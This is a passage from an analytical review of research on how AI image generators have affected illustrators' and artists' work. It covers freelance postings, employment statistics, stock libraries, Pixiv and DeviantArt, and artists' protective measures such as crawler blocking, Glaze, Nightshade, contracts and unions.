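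Liu and colleagues suggest that image generators may have been too narrow or too weak to affect many kinds of online job, which is plausible for the weaker programs of 2022 and early 2023. Once the three studies' estimates are put on a similar scale, most of them fit a fall of around a tenth in online image jobs during the first year. A fall as large as a fifth depends on choosing a comparison that favours a large fall.

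### Artists in national statistics

Online marketplaces show only part of the trade, because most book covers and advertising campaigns never appear on sites like Upwork. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) instead uses two US government datasets covering 2017 to 2024. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics come from employers and leave out the self-employed, while the American Community Survey questions individuals and so includes freelancers.

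*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article by Makridis for the polling company Gallup, compares artistic occupations using an exposure index, which scores the share of an occupation's tasks that an AI system could perform or assist with. If a language model could help with five of an occupation's ten tasks, the occupation would score about 0.5. Music directors and composers score 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, art directors about 0.50, craft artists 0.27 and dancers 0.04. If AI had hurt artists' pay by 2024, animators' earnings should have fallen behind those of craft artists.

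Earnings did not clearly fall. In the employers' data, the estimated effect was close to zero and slightly positive. In the survey of individuals, earnings in the occupations more exposed to AI rose modestly in 2023, and the gain faded somewhat in 2024. Employment in some of these occupations grew more slowly in 2023, but the result depended on the method. The clearest change was a rise in working hours from 2022 onwards. An artist who works longer for the same income earns less per hour, which a study of annual earnings would miss. But AI is unlikely to explain all of the increase in hours, because ChatGPT was not released until 30 November 2022.

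The index is a poor measure of the threat to illustrators because it scores what language models can do. A language model can help an illustrator read briefs, write pitches and send invoices, but an image generator replaces the drawing. An art director could easily rank as more exposed than the illustrators whose commissions she now replaces with generated images. Illustrators with low scores would then be in the comparison group, and their losses would make the more exposed artists appear to be doing well.

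In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that indices of this kind measure whether a machine could do a task but leave out the legal, economic and social reasons why an employer might not let it. For illustrators, these reasons include clients' worries about copyright and reputation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also conclude that it remains unclear whether exposure helps or harms workers.

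Makridis's findings are good evidence against a general collapse in American artists' earnings by 2024. They provide little information about illustrators, because US statistics combine illustrators with painters and sculptors.

### Freelance image work in 2025 and 2026

The data in the three marketplace studies ends between April and August 2023, well before the improved generators of 2025 and 2026. Most of the newer data covers all freelance work or lacks a comparison group.

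The most detailed figures on image work come from Chin and colleagues, who report how the mix of posts on Upwork changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Working back from the changes they give produces the following picture:

| Category | Share of posts, early 2025 | Share of posts, early 2026 | Relative change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
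| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| 3D modelling and computer-aided design | 1.30% | 1.34% | +3% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Illustration's share of posts on Upwork fell by about a ninth in a year when graphic design's share barely changed. The report does not give the total number of posts, so the number of illustration posts may have held steady or even risen. If the total grew by 13 per cent, clients asked for just as much illustration as before. Some of the drop in share may also reflect growth in other categories, since mobile app development alone gained more than two percentage points.

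Chin and colleagues also classified more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations by the same categories. Art and illustration accounted for 5.9 per cent of them, over five times its share of Upwork posts. People clearly use ChatGPT for pictures they would once have needed someone else to draw, but many of these conversations were personal, and people who turn a family photograph into a cartoon would rarely have hired an illustrator to do it. Across 63 kinds of work, the kinds people did relatively often in ChatGPT tended to lose share on Upwork, though about a third did not fit this pattern. OpenAI and Upwork wrote the report together, and both have an interest in its conclusion that freelancers still have a role alongside AI.

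Spending records show a steeper decline in freelance hiring, but they do not separate illustration from other work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines payments by customers of Ramp, an American expense-management company where Stevens works. The share of their spending that went to marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

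Part of that fall would have happened anyway. Stevens selected firms that had used the marketplaces in both of the first two quarters of 2022, and some firms in any such group will have finished a project or hired staff by 2025. Their marketplace spending did not start shrinking until the third quarter of 2024, so at first its share fell because other spending grew faster. Stevens estimates that the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. He acknowledges that those firms were already spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, which casts doubt on the parallel trends assumption his method relies on.

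Price seems to matter more to clients than it used to. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win, then measured how much it relied on experience, education and reputation, and how much on hourly rate. In work most exposed to language models, the importance of experience, education and reputation fell by about 7.8 per cent relative to work with no exposure, and the importance of price rose by about 1.1 per cent. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and the effects were largest at the end of the period.

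These changes in what is useful to a model are small, and the exposure scores again refer to language models. If illustration has followed the same path, though, that would help explain why Hui and colleagues found no protection for the most successful designers. Clients have less reason to pay for 15 years of experience if they think anyone with a generator can produce an acceptable logo.

### Job advertisements and creative employment

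Advertisements for salaried image-makers fell sharply in 2025. Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?* analysed nearly 180 million job postings worldwide, comparing 2025 with 2024 by job title. According to a summary by Aigazine, postings fell by 33 per cent for computer graphics artists and 28 per cent for photographers, against 8 per cent for all jobs. Relative to postings for all jobs, that is a fall of about 27 per cent for computer graphics artists and 22 per cent for photographers.

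That comparison is too crude to show how much AI contributed. Postings for compliance specialists, who check that companies follow regulations, fell by 29 per cent in the same data, and image generators cannot explain that fall. Many computer graphics artists work in film and games, where studios have had other reasons to cut staff. Whether postings rose or fell also depends on the source and period. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* counted an 8 per cent rise in US postings for creative professionals between September 2025 and April 2026.

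Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculates that the US lost more than 200,000 jobs in media, film and the arts over four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. The only comparable losses in modern US history came with the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. He thinks it is extremely difficult to say how many of these jobs were lost to AI, partly because media companies want to avoid a public backlash and protect their copyrights, so they keep quiet about using it. His total counts jobs by industry, not occupation, so it includes accountants at film studios but not illustrators at banks.

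The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, tried to remove the effect of industry by comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same industry. For each additional 10 percentage points in the share of tasks AI could automate, postings were 5 per cent lower by the end of 2023 and about 8 per cent lower by early 2025. This widening gap is consistent with employers gradually adopting the technology, but the result is an average across all occupations, and the effect on image work may be much larger or smaller.

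### Beginners

Illustrators and designers often start out with cheap, simple commissions, which image generators do well. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old graphic designer and video editor in Bangladesh, told Hasan that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result.

Research on other occupations gives some support to this fear. In a review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior staff aged 22 to 25 by 13 per cent, and that demand for novices has also fallen on online marketplaces. In Denmark, however, the effects on employment and pay were below 1 per cent. Neither result is specific to image-makers. They also note that Chinese employers have been asking less often for design skills, which is more relevant to image-makers but covers all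 levels of experience.

Liu and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of newly registered freelancers bidding for work exposed to language models fell by about 13 per cent relative to other work. They did not report a comparable figure for image work. If illustration has had a similar drop in newcomers, the remaining freelancers' average earnings could hold steady and would not reflect that loss.

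Hui and colleagues' finding that high earners lost more can be reconciled with the evidence on juniors. An employer that uses AI for routine drawing can manage without a trainee and keep the art director. On a marketplace, clients pay by the job and have no art director to keep, so a beginner with an image generator may win work from a more expensive veteran. Beginners would then get a larger share of fewer jobs, probably at lower prices.

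The freelance studies can't show how beginners in illustration have fared since then, because their samples leave out newcomers. Hui and colleagues included only people with a profile by April 2023. Siddiq and Zhang's data run to March 2026, but they included only freelancers who had won a contract in 2022. An illustrator who graduated in 2025, joined Upwork and never got a first job would not appear in either study.

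## Measured effects on stock images and online galleries

Job posts and job advertisements show only the work that clients stop ordering. Artists who use stock libraries and online galleries make their pictures first, then wait for someone to license them, bookmark them or pay to see more, so they can lose income without losing a client.

Suppose a library holds 100 pictures of sleeping foxes, and 20 buyers a month each license one. New sellers add 100 generated foxes, and the wider choice attracts ten more buyers. If buyers don't care how a picture was made, the library's total sales rise by half, but sales of the human-made foxes fall from 20 a month to 15. Some artists then stop uploading foxes because the pictures no longer earn enough to justify the work, and the generated share grows again. How much income artists lose depends on whether the number of buyers grows as fast as the number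 of pictures.

### A stock library that admitted generated images

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, measured this process in one of the largest stock libraries, which they do not name. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist gets 33 per cent of the net price of each. On a $30 plan for ten images, that is $1 per image. The library charges the same for every image, so sellers of generated images could not undercut other sellers.

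In December 2022 the library announced that it would accept generated images if sellers labelled them, and it began accepting them six months later. For copyright reasons, it excluded them from "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news. This exclusion let Goldberg and Lam use difference-in-differences to compare 395 searches for brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel, with more than 1,400 ordinary searches, such as "tennis ball". Their data cover 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists, and they count an image as sold if anyone has ever licensed it.

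The study exists in two versions. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, the abstract of a talk, gives revised figures. The 2025 version also contains two sets of numbers, one in its introduction and one that follows from its regressions:

| Change once the library accepted generated images | 2025 introduction | 2025 regressions | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +78% | +119% | +136% |
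| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Images sold | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold per new image | −22% | −33% | −23% |
| Human sellers | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| New human-made images | no percentage | −20% | −15% |
| Human-made images sold | no percentage | −32% | −28% |

The two sets of 2025 figures differ because Goldberg and Lam treat changes in logarithms as percentages in the introduction. The regression for new images gives 0.786, which is a rise of 119 per cent (e^0.786 = 2.19), as they say later. The larger figure also fits their remark that the newcomers were more productive than established sellers. If images had risen by 78 per cent and sellers by 88 per cent, the average seller would have uploaded less than before.

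The row for images sold per new image is a rough calculation that divides the growth in images sold by the growth in new images. The introduction's figures give 1.39 ÷ 1.78 = 0.78, a fall of 22 per cent. The regressions give 1.48 ÷ 2.19, a fall of about a third, and the 2026 figures give 1.82 ÷ 2.36, a fall of 23 per cent. In all three cases, sales rose, but the number of new images rose much faster.

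For human-made images alone, the regressions and the 2026 abstract both imply that sales per new image fell by about 15 per cent. Before the change, about 24 of every 100 new images in the ordinary searches sold. At $1 per sale, an artist who uploaded 100 images would have earned about $24, and about $20 after the fall. To earn $24 again, she would have to upload about 118 images, which a competitor using an image generator can make in an afternoon.

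Many human sellers left before they had any generated images to compete with. In the six months between the announcement and the opening, the number of human sellers fell by about 16 per cent relative to the brand searches, most of the eventual 22 per cent fall. Goldberg and Lam think the artists disliked the policy. One artist wrote on a sellers' forum at the time, "how can we compete?" These artists may have been right about what was coming, but because the fall began with the announcement, it measures fear or protest as well as lost sales.

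Goldberg and Lam conclude that mostly weaker artists left, because the remaining human-made images scored slightly higher on a measure of quality. The measure is a model's prediction of whether an image will sell, based on what sold before generated images arrived. In the 2025 regressions, the score of new human-made images rose by only about 0.2 per cent, which is thin evidence that mostly weaker artists left. Their figures on market concentration also suggest that some successful artists left. Among human sellers, an index that adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares rose from about 1,400 to 1,940, roughly equivalent to going from seven equal sellers to five.

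The 2025 paper's abstract describes small niche markets as "particularly at risk", but its results show a larger fall in sales in large markets. Sales of human-made images fell by 23 per cent in small markets and 38 per cent in large ones, even though small markets had the larger influx of new images, a rise of about 163 per cent compared with 85 per cent.

Sales of human sellers' images fell by almost a third both in markets for images of people and in other markets, even though the library requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture. Fewer human sellers left the markets for images of people, about 20 per cent against 24 per cent elsewhere, but staying did not protect their income.

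The comparison with brand searches may exaggerate the decline elsewhere. Artists who gave up on ordinary subjects could have moved to brand images, where the library still banned generated ones, and so inflated the comparison group. Goldberg and Lam tested this by giving more weight to brand searches whose images looked least like the ordinary ones, and got broadly similar results. When they instead matched searches of similar size and activity, the growth in new images shrank to 57 per cent and the growth in sales to 26 per cent, but sales of human-made images still fell by 38 per cent. The fall in human-made sales is therefore better established than the size of the overall growth.

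### What buyers gained

Buyers benefited most clearly. They found images that suited them better, although prices did not fall. They also value images that nobody else has used, so they benefit from a constant supply of new ones. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, an article from Stanford's business school, quotes Goldberg as saying that people are buying more, with more variety and some improvement in quality.

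The gain may be smaller than the sales figures suggest. An image licensed 500 times counts as one sale, the same as an image licensed once. Buyers whose plans allow ten images a month might license ten both before and after the change, but if they chose a wider variety, more images would sell at least once. The data also show whether an image sold but not when, so Goldberg and Lam assumed that images sold in their first month. When they spread the sales over a more realistic period, total growth fell from 48 to 13 per cent, while the loss of human-made sales stayed at about a third.

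The evidence on variety is weaker still. The 2025 paper's introduction reports a rise of 28 to 35 per cent, but the main measure rose by only 0.005 from an average of about 0.081, or roughly 6 per cent. That measure records how widely each month's images spread around the market's earlier average, and among human-made images it fell slightly. In 2026 Goldberg described the generated images as heavily concentrated around similar characteristics, which could limit their value, and reported that human artists had moved into niches. Generators tend to produce whatever is most usual, so a library can add thousands of generated images of foxes that look much alike.

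The library and people who sell generated images gain if more choice brings in more subscribers, although each of those sellers' images is less likely to sell as more are added. Goldberg told Waikar that he was not sure it was bad for less competitive sellers to be forced out. Goldberg and Lam did not try to weigh buyers' gains against artists' losses, which would require knowing how much better the chosen images were and what the departing artists did next.

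### Lost attention on Pixiv

Unlike buyers in a stock library, most viewers on Pixiv, the anime and manga site, pay nothing, and artists' income depends on attention. Kim and colleagues studied the site before and after NovelAI launched its image generator in October 2022, comparing about 675,000 established illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists from April 2021 to March 2023. In November 2022, generated pictures made up 22 per cent of new illustrations but only 4 per cent of new comics, because the generators of the time could not keep characters consistent.

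Fewer than 0.5 per cent of established artists posted mainly generated work after the launch, though this figure would not include those who used a generator only for ideas or sketches. Illustrators who joined after the launch account for almost 90 per cent of all generated posts. About 23,000 of these new illustrators posted mainly generated work, uploading 15 pictures a month each, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

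Established illustrators uploaded 10.1 per cent less than they would have if their uploads had followed the same trend as those of comic artists. The fall was about 15 per cent for the most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators, who posted more than 12 pictures a month, while the least active half posted 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that generators helped less experienced artists with sketches or details. They also warn that studies limited to popular artists can overstate the average effect.

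Attention fell more than uploads did. New bookmarks per illustration dropped 28.5 to 32.4 per cent relative to comics. Newly posted illustrations by people got about 75 bookmarks a month each, so an illustrator who posted ten would have collected about 750. If she now posts nine and each gets 30 per cent fewer, she collects about 470. If one bookmark in 150 leads to a paid subscription, she gains about three new subscribers instead of five.

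The researchers also checked whether artists lost more where they faced more generated pictures. Much of Pixiv's art is fan art of existing games, comics and shows, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact. For each franchise, the researchers divided the monthly number of generated illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. This ratio was highest for Genshin Impact and among the lowest for the comedy manga Gintama.

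Bookmarks fell much more in worlds with high scores. The researchers estimate that a world where generated pictures arrived at half the rate of earlier posting would lose about 45 per cent more of its bookmarks per picture than a world with none. Its illustrators' uploads would fall by only about 7 per cent more, and that difference might be due to chance. Illustrators attached to a game may keep drawing its characters long after its audience has shrunk.

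Some artists adjusted their subjects. The 15 per cent of illustrators who were most exposed had used the tags most popular with generator users, such as descriptions of a character's hair or clothes, about 20 per cent of the time, and that share fell by about two percentage points. Illustrators in the worlds with the largest influx of generated images also spread their work over slightly more worlds, by an average of 0.06 a month. Both changes are too small to have made up for much of the lost attention.

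### Comic artists as a comparison group

The Pixiv results depend on the assumption that, without NovelAI, illustrators would have followed the same trend as comic artists. Uploads by the two groups moved together in the months before the launch, which supports the comparison, but the launch may have affected comic artists too. If viewers tired of generated illustrations and spent more time on comics, the comparison would count the shift twice, as a loss for illustrations and a gain for comics. For example, if bookmarks per illustration fell by 15 per cent and bookmarks per comic rose by 20 per cent, the relative fall would be 29 per cent. Generated comics, though rare, would bias the result towards a smaller effect by hurting comic artists.

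The hundredth Comic Market, a huge fair for self-published work, took place in August 2022, two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues think comic artists posted more to advertise their books, which would explain why bookmarks for the two groups diverged that month. They treat the divergence as a one-time deviation.

The finding about artists who sell their work is the most sensitive to this problem. Kim and colleagues classed artists as commercial if their posts linked to shops or subscription sites. They report that uploads fell by 14.3 per cent for commercial illustrators and 9.4 per cent for other illustrators, each relative to comic artists of the same kind, commercial or not. But commercial comic artists posted about 12 per cent more after the launch, relative to other comic artists. Measured against non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about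 4 per cent. The 14.3 per cent figure is right if whatever led commercial comic artists to post more would have had the same effect on commercial illustrators. If the cause was specific to comics, such as the return of fairs after the pandemic, commercial illustrators may not have cut back more than other illustrators.

The estimate may also leave out the artists who were hurt most. The data include each artist only from her first post to her last, so an illustrator who quit in November 2022 drops out instead of being counted as posting nothing. If more illustrators than comic artists quit because of NovelAI, the true fall in uploads was larger than 10.1 per cent.

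### Withdrawal from DeviantArt

Artists may also post less because they object to how a site treats their work. On 11 November 2022 the online gallery DeviantArt launched an image generator, DreamUp, and by default made every artwork on the site available for training AI. After two days of protest it reversed the default, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting.

In *Hiding From Generative AI* (2024), Sijie Lin followed 4,947 DeviantArt members until the end of 2023. The site had featured all of them before 2021, and none labelled any work as AI-generated. After the launch, the 4,388 digital artists, who paint on tablets or in Photoshop, posted 21 per cent fewer works than expected from the trend among the 559 craft artists, who make things like dolls and jewellery. A simpler statistical method gives a fall of 12 per cent, which is too uncertain to distinguish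 from zero. Craft artists posted slightly more after the launch, which widens the gap, but Lin could not include artists who had deleted their accounts before the data collection, which narrows it.

Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also had professional Instagram accounts. Compared with craft artists, the digital artists posted about 24 per cent less on DeviantArt but only 6 per cent less on Instagram, and the Instagram figure is not clearly different from zero. If generators in general had discouraged the digital artists or taken their customers, the artists would probably have posted less on Instagram too. More likely, they kept making pictures but posted fewer of them on DeviantArt because they no longer trusted the site.

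This comparison is suggestive but imprecise because it includes only 170 craft artists. The data are consistent with anything from no fall to a 42 per cent fall on DeviantArt, and from an 18 per cent fall to an 8 per cent rise on Instagram, so the two ranges overlap. But other research that Lin summarises supports the idea of withdrawal. After a stock site put photographers' pictures into a public data set for AI research, those photographers cut their uploads by 40 per cent. Artists on the platform LOFTER posted 40 to 50 per cent less after it introduced a generator, and their posting did not recover after it removed the tool.

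Digital artists on DeviantArt, unlike those on Pixiv, did not clearly lose attention. After the launch, views per work were about 2 per cent higher and favourites, the closest equivalent of Pixiv's bookmarks, were about 6 per cent lower. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but the range of uncertainty around the favourites estimate makes a fall as large as Pixiv's unlikely. In a talk also called *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2025), Lin attributed the smaller number of posts to anger or fear of future competition.

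The samples probably explain part of this difference. DeviantArt had singled out all of Lin's artists for praise, and the digital artists had an average of about 6,600 followers, who see an artist's new work without searching for it. The Pixiv sample includes hundreds of thousands of artists whom viewers find mainly through tags, where large numbers of generated pictures push their work down the page. Little-known artists are therefore more likely to go unseen on a site, while established artists are better able to leave in protest.

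About 11 per cent of the featured artists in Lin's wider sample had posted at least one AI-tagged work, a much looser criterion than the one used for Pixiv's 0.5 per cent. Those who had been on the site from the start posted 55 to 60 per cent more after the launch. Some newcomers posted far more. AI users who joined in August 2023 averaged about 1,500 works a month in their first three months, but works by such newcomers got fewer downloads than those of earlier members.

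### Uploads and income

None of the three studies measures what artists earn. The study of the stock library comes closest, because artists there get paid each time someone licenses an image. But it counts each image as sold only once, so it reveals little about the income of an artist whose best photograph used to sell every week. Artists can also sell the same images through several libraries, so a loss in one may not be a loss overall.

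An artist on Pixiv may upload fewer free pictures because she has moved more of them behind her monthly subscription, perhaps to keep them away from generators, and her income may hold steady or rise. Another artist may post as often as ever but get fewer paid requests. A drop in bookmarks is more worrying than a drop in uploads, since artists find new customers through the attention their work gets. But the people who stopped bookmarking may not be the ones who would have paid, and existing subscribers may stay. Kim and colleagues point out that the artists they studied may also earn money on other sites.

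Artists who withdraw from DeviantArt to keep their work out of training data can lose a lot of income. The most successful artists there can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month from subscriptions, commissions and other sales, and game and animation companies use the site to find people to hire. Lin examined prices for paid high-resolution downloads and found no clear change, but only 252 artists sold such downloads.

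### Whether the results hold for newer generators

The Pixiv study's data ends six months after NovelAI's launch, the DeviantArt study's at the end of 2023, and the stock library's in 2024. All three therefore predate the generators of 2025 and 2026, which are much better at keeping a character consistent from scene to scene.

Generators that can keep a character consistent across images threaten comic artists, who served as the comparison group in the Pixiv study. If a researcher repeated the study now and uploads by illustrators and comic artists had both fallen by 20 per cent, the difference between the groups would be zero and the method would show no effect. A new study would need a comparison group that generators still can't replace, such as the makers of dolls and jewellery in Lin's study. The earlier finding that comic artists were less affected reflects a technical limit of 2022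 and is not evidence that they are safe today.

Goldberg and Lam thought buyers were unlikely to generate images themselves, because they come to a library for images with reliable sources and rights. Rising sales were consistent with this view. As generators improve, however, more buyers may make their own images instead of searching for them. The library's total sales would then fall, and sellers of generated images would lose customers along with photographers.

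More recent evidence of crowding out comes from books rather than pictures. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI detection on 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026. Books with more than a quarter of their text detected as AI-written made up a large share of the catalogue but a smaller share of sales. Their share of sales was still growing in 2026, and they were taking more of the top places in the rankings from books with no detected AI text. Books with no detected AI text lost most in genres where AI writing had spread furthest, especially where many titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Kindle Unlimited readers, like the stock library's subscribers, pay the same whichever titles they choose.

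## How artists protect their work and income, and what it achieves

The artists who stopped posting on DeviantArt in 2022 probably wanted to keep their pictures away from AI developers. Others have since tried to do the same with software, contracts and lawsuits. Even if this works, it may not protect their income, because an image generator that has never processed an illustrator's woodcuts can still produce a picture of a fox asleep in a library, which her publisher can use instead of hiring her. Some artists therefore try to protect their income directly, for instance by selling visibly handmade work or bargaining together.

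### Taking work offline and turning crawlers away

Developers gather most training pictures with crawlers, programs that visit websites and download what they find. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 artists who share work online, about two thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. Eighty-three per cent had taken steps to protect themselves from AI. Many posted less or uploaded smaller versions of their work, and some left Instagram for Cara, a portfolio site that bans generated pictures. In January 2026, members of the Association of Photographers reported putting 46 per cent fewer photographs on their websites than a year earlier, though part of that fall may be because different members answered.

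Crawlers can't collect a picture that never goes online. But an artist who keeps her work offline can't recall the copies that developers already hold, and she doesn't control the ones that clients post, such as a book cover on a bookseller's page. She also loses attention that could bring in customers. Posting a smaller version keeps some of that attention but offers little protection, since developers trained the first Stable Diffusion on pictures only 512 pixels square.

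An artist can also leave her pictures online and ask crawlers to stay away, usually with a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner lists the crawlers that may not visit. Crawlers don't have to obey it. When Liu, Luo and colleagues tested this on their own sites, most of the crawlers that large companies use to collect training data complied, but ByteDance's did not. Most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants ignored the file.

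Few artists could use robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Fifty-nine per cent of those surveyed had never heard of it. Of 1,182 artists' websites examined, over 78 per cent ran on one of eight hosting services, and only the paid version of Wix let artists edit the file. Squarespace offered a setting to disallow AI crawlers, which 17 per cent of its artists had turned on. Carbonmade disallowed AI crawlers on every artist's site by default.

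Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, can block crawlers outright. In 2026 Patreon began using Cloudflare to block known training crawlers while still allowing search engines, 404 Media reported. Liu, Luo and colleagues found that this kind of blocking was stronger than robots.txt, but the lists of crawlers were incomplete. They also found that it could not stop Google or Meta from training on a site's content. Google, for example, has no separate training crawler to block, only a name that site owners can list in robots.txt.

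### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists alter their pictures so that models learn the wrong thing from them. In one survey, 71 per cent of the artists who had taken protective steps used Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago that makes such alterations. That is about 59 per cent of everyone surveyed. The share among artists in general is probably lower, because two of the researchers helped create Glaze and the survey spread through artists' professional networks.

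Glaze is meant to stop people from training a model on an artist's pictures to reproduce her style. It picks a very different style, such as thick oil paint for a woodcut, and calculates small changes to the pixels that make the picture resemble that style to the software a model uses to read images. A person still sees a woodcut, perhaps with a faint texture, but a model trained on the altered files learns something closer to oil paint.

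Nightshade, from the same team, targets general models. It might alter a picture of a fox so that training software processes it as a teapot, even though it is still captioned "fox". With enough of these pictures in the training data, prompts for foxes would start to produce teapots. A single artist gains almost nothing directly from using it. It is meant to make scraping without permission risky enough that developers would rather pay for licences.

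Neither program can protect unaltered copies that others already have, and changes that confuse one model may have little effect on a later one. Other researchers have weakened such protection with simple steps, such as adding noise to the picture and enlarging it. Once the artist has posted a protected picture, an imitator can wait for a better way to remove the protection. Even if Glaze worked perfectly, it would only stop people from imitating her style, so she could still lose a client who is happy with any woodcut.

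### Contracts and platform rules

An illustrator's contract can bar the client from training a model on the artwork, feeding it into a generator or altering it with one. If the client trained a model on the work anyway, the illustrator would only have to show that it broke the contract, whereas without that clause the dispute could depend on fair use, a part of copyright law that American courts are still applying to AI.

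A contract clause that forbids AI training binds only the client. It doesn't bind a developer that copies an illustrator's book cover from a bookseller's page, and she would probably never find out. Companies can also use contracts to obtain the right to train on an artist's work. Doctorow writes that big game studios make voice actors begin recording sessions by granting permission to train AI on their voices. An illustrator who signs a work-for-hire agreement has few rights left with which to refuse AI training.

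Platforms can protect thousands of artists at once, but the default setting matters a great deal. After mass protests over generated images in December 2022, ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with video game artists, introduced a NoAI tag that let artists forbid training on their work. The tag was off by default because, the company explained in *NoAI Tagging on Projects*, it did not want to become a gatekeeper that stifled AI research.

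Epic Games sold ArtStation to KitBash, a 3D art company, in August 2026. According to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*, the new owners turned the tag on for all new and existing projects in September and began working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers. They said ArtStation has no agreements that let AI companies scrape its content. Blocking is stronger than the tag, which is only a request. In October 2024, Liu, Luo and colleagues found a similar tag on just 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites, so crawler developers have had little reason to look for it.

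Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, reports that artists' reactions to ArtStation's measures against AI ranged from "finally" to complaints that they came too late because crawlers had already had years to copy the site. ArtStation still accepts generated pictures and has admitted that its labels and filters did not stop them from swamping search results. Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, reports that some artists thought a ban would be an easier solution.

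Labels alone may not be enough to protect artists. In October 2022, the month NovelAI launched its image generator, the illustration site Pixiv began labelling generated pictures, ranking them separately and letting users hide them. Established illustrators there still lost a large share of their bookmarks, though they might have lost more without the labels.

Protest has sometimes worked faster than any of these tools. The company behind Clip Studio Paint, a drawing program popular with manga artists, announced a built-in image generator in late 2022 and dropped it within days because artists objected.

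### Proof of process and false accusations

To enforce a ban on generated pictures, someone has to decide which pictures are generated. Artists can help show that they made a picture themselves by keeping their sketches and layered files, or by recording the screen as they draw, which some drawing programs do automatically. Clients have a reason to ask for this evidence, since pictures made with prompts alone get no copyright in the United States.

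A recording of an artist at work is good evidence that a person drew the lines, but it doesn't show where the idea came from, because the artist could be copying a generated picture by hand. It also helps only if the accuser is willing to look at it. In December 2022 moderators of Reddit's r/Art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran after mistaking one of Moran's digital paintings for AI work. Moran offered to show the working files, but a moderator replied that the design looked so much like AI that it made no difference.

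Even careful judges will accuse many innocent artists if few entries are generated. Suppose a competition has 1,000 entries, of which 100 are generated. The judges catch 90 of them but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the 900 human-made entries, which is 45 people, so a third of the 135 accused are innocent. If only 20 entries are generated, the same judges catch 18 and wrongly suspect 49, so almost three quarters of the accused are innocent. The better artists obey a ban, the larger the share of accusations that are false, and because art directors are ready to blacklist offenders, a false accusation can lose an artist work. Asking every finalist for working files would be fairer than asking only those whose style looks suspicious.

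### Selling visibly handmade work

Some artists have turned to visibly handmade work. *The Market for Imperfection*, an article based on conversations with illustration agents and artists at the end of 2025, describes a revival of woodblock printing, linocuts, hand lettering and visible brushstrokes. The Central Illustration Agency in London had just signed a Japanese woodblock printmaker, and IllustrationX had added a linocut artist. The article predicts that machines will do more routine illustration, that distinctive work will keep its price, and that competent illustrators whose work is hard to tell apart will suffer most.

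According to the article's subtitle, visible brushstrokes "command a premium", but the article gives no prices, and agents have an interest in saying that their artists are in demand. A generator can also imitate the look of a linocut, so buyers who care who made an image need proof beyond its texture. Artists can avoid this problem more easily by selling original prints and paintings as objects, as the article says some now do.

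*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) cites research by Małecki and colleagues in which people appreciated artworks less when they were labelled AI-generated, whatever their quality. This supports the idea that people prefer human work, but the research measured appreciation, and people may prefer a handmade cover without being willing to pay more for it. Researchers could test this by offering buyers the same picture under different labels and having them spend their own money. The stock library described earlier can't settle the question because it charged the same price for every image.

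The premium would also have to be large. If an illustrator loses a share s of her commissions, the remaining clients have to pay 1/(1 − s) times the old fee to keep her income the same. That means 25 per cent more if she loses a fifth of her commissions, and two and a half times the old fee if she loses six in ten. The fee would have to be higher still if carving a linocut takes her longer than drawing on a tablet.

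### Unions and the British campaign

Unions can negotiate over both pay and control. Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike in 2023 and won an agreement under which studios may not require them to use AI, must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated, and may not use generated text to reduce a writer's credit. A similar agreement for illustrators would give someone who redraws an AI-generated image the same credit as someone who draws one from scratch.

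Illustrators would struggle to get such an agreement. Few of the artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey belonged to a union, and American competition law can treat independent freelancers who agree on fees as a price-fixing cartel. The writers also had an unusual advantage because their union negotiates with all the major employers at once. Doctorow calls this "sectoral bargaining" and says it is illegal in nearly every other American labour market.

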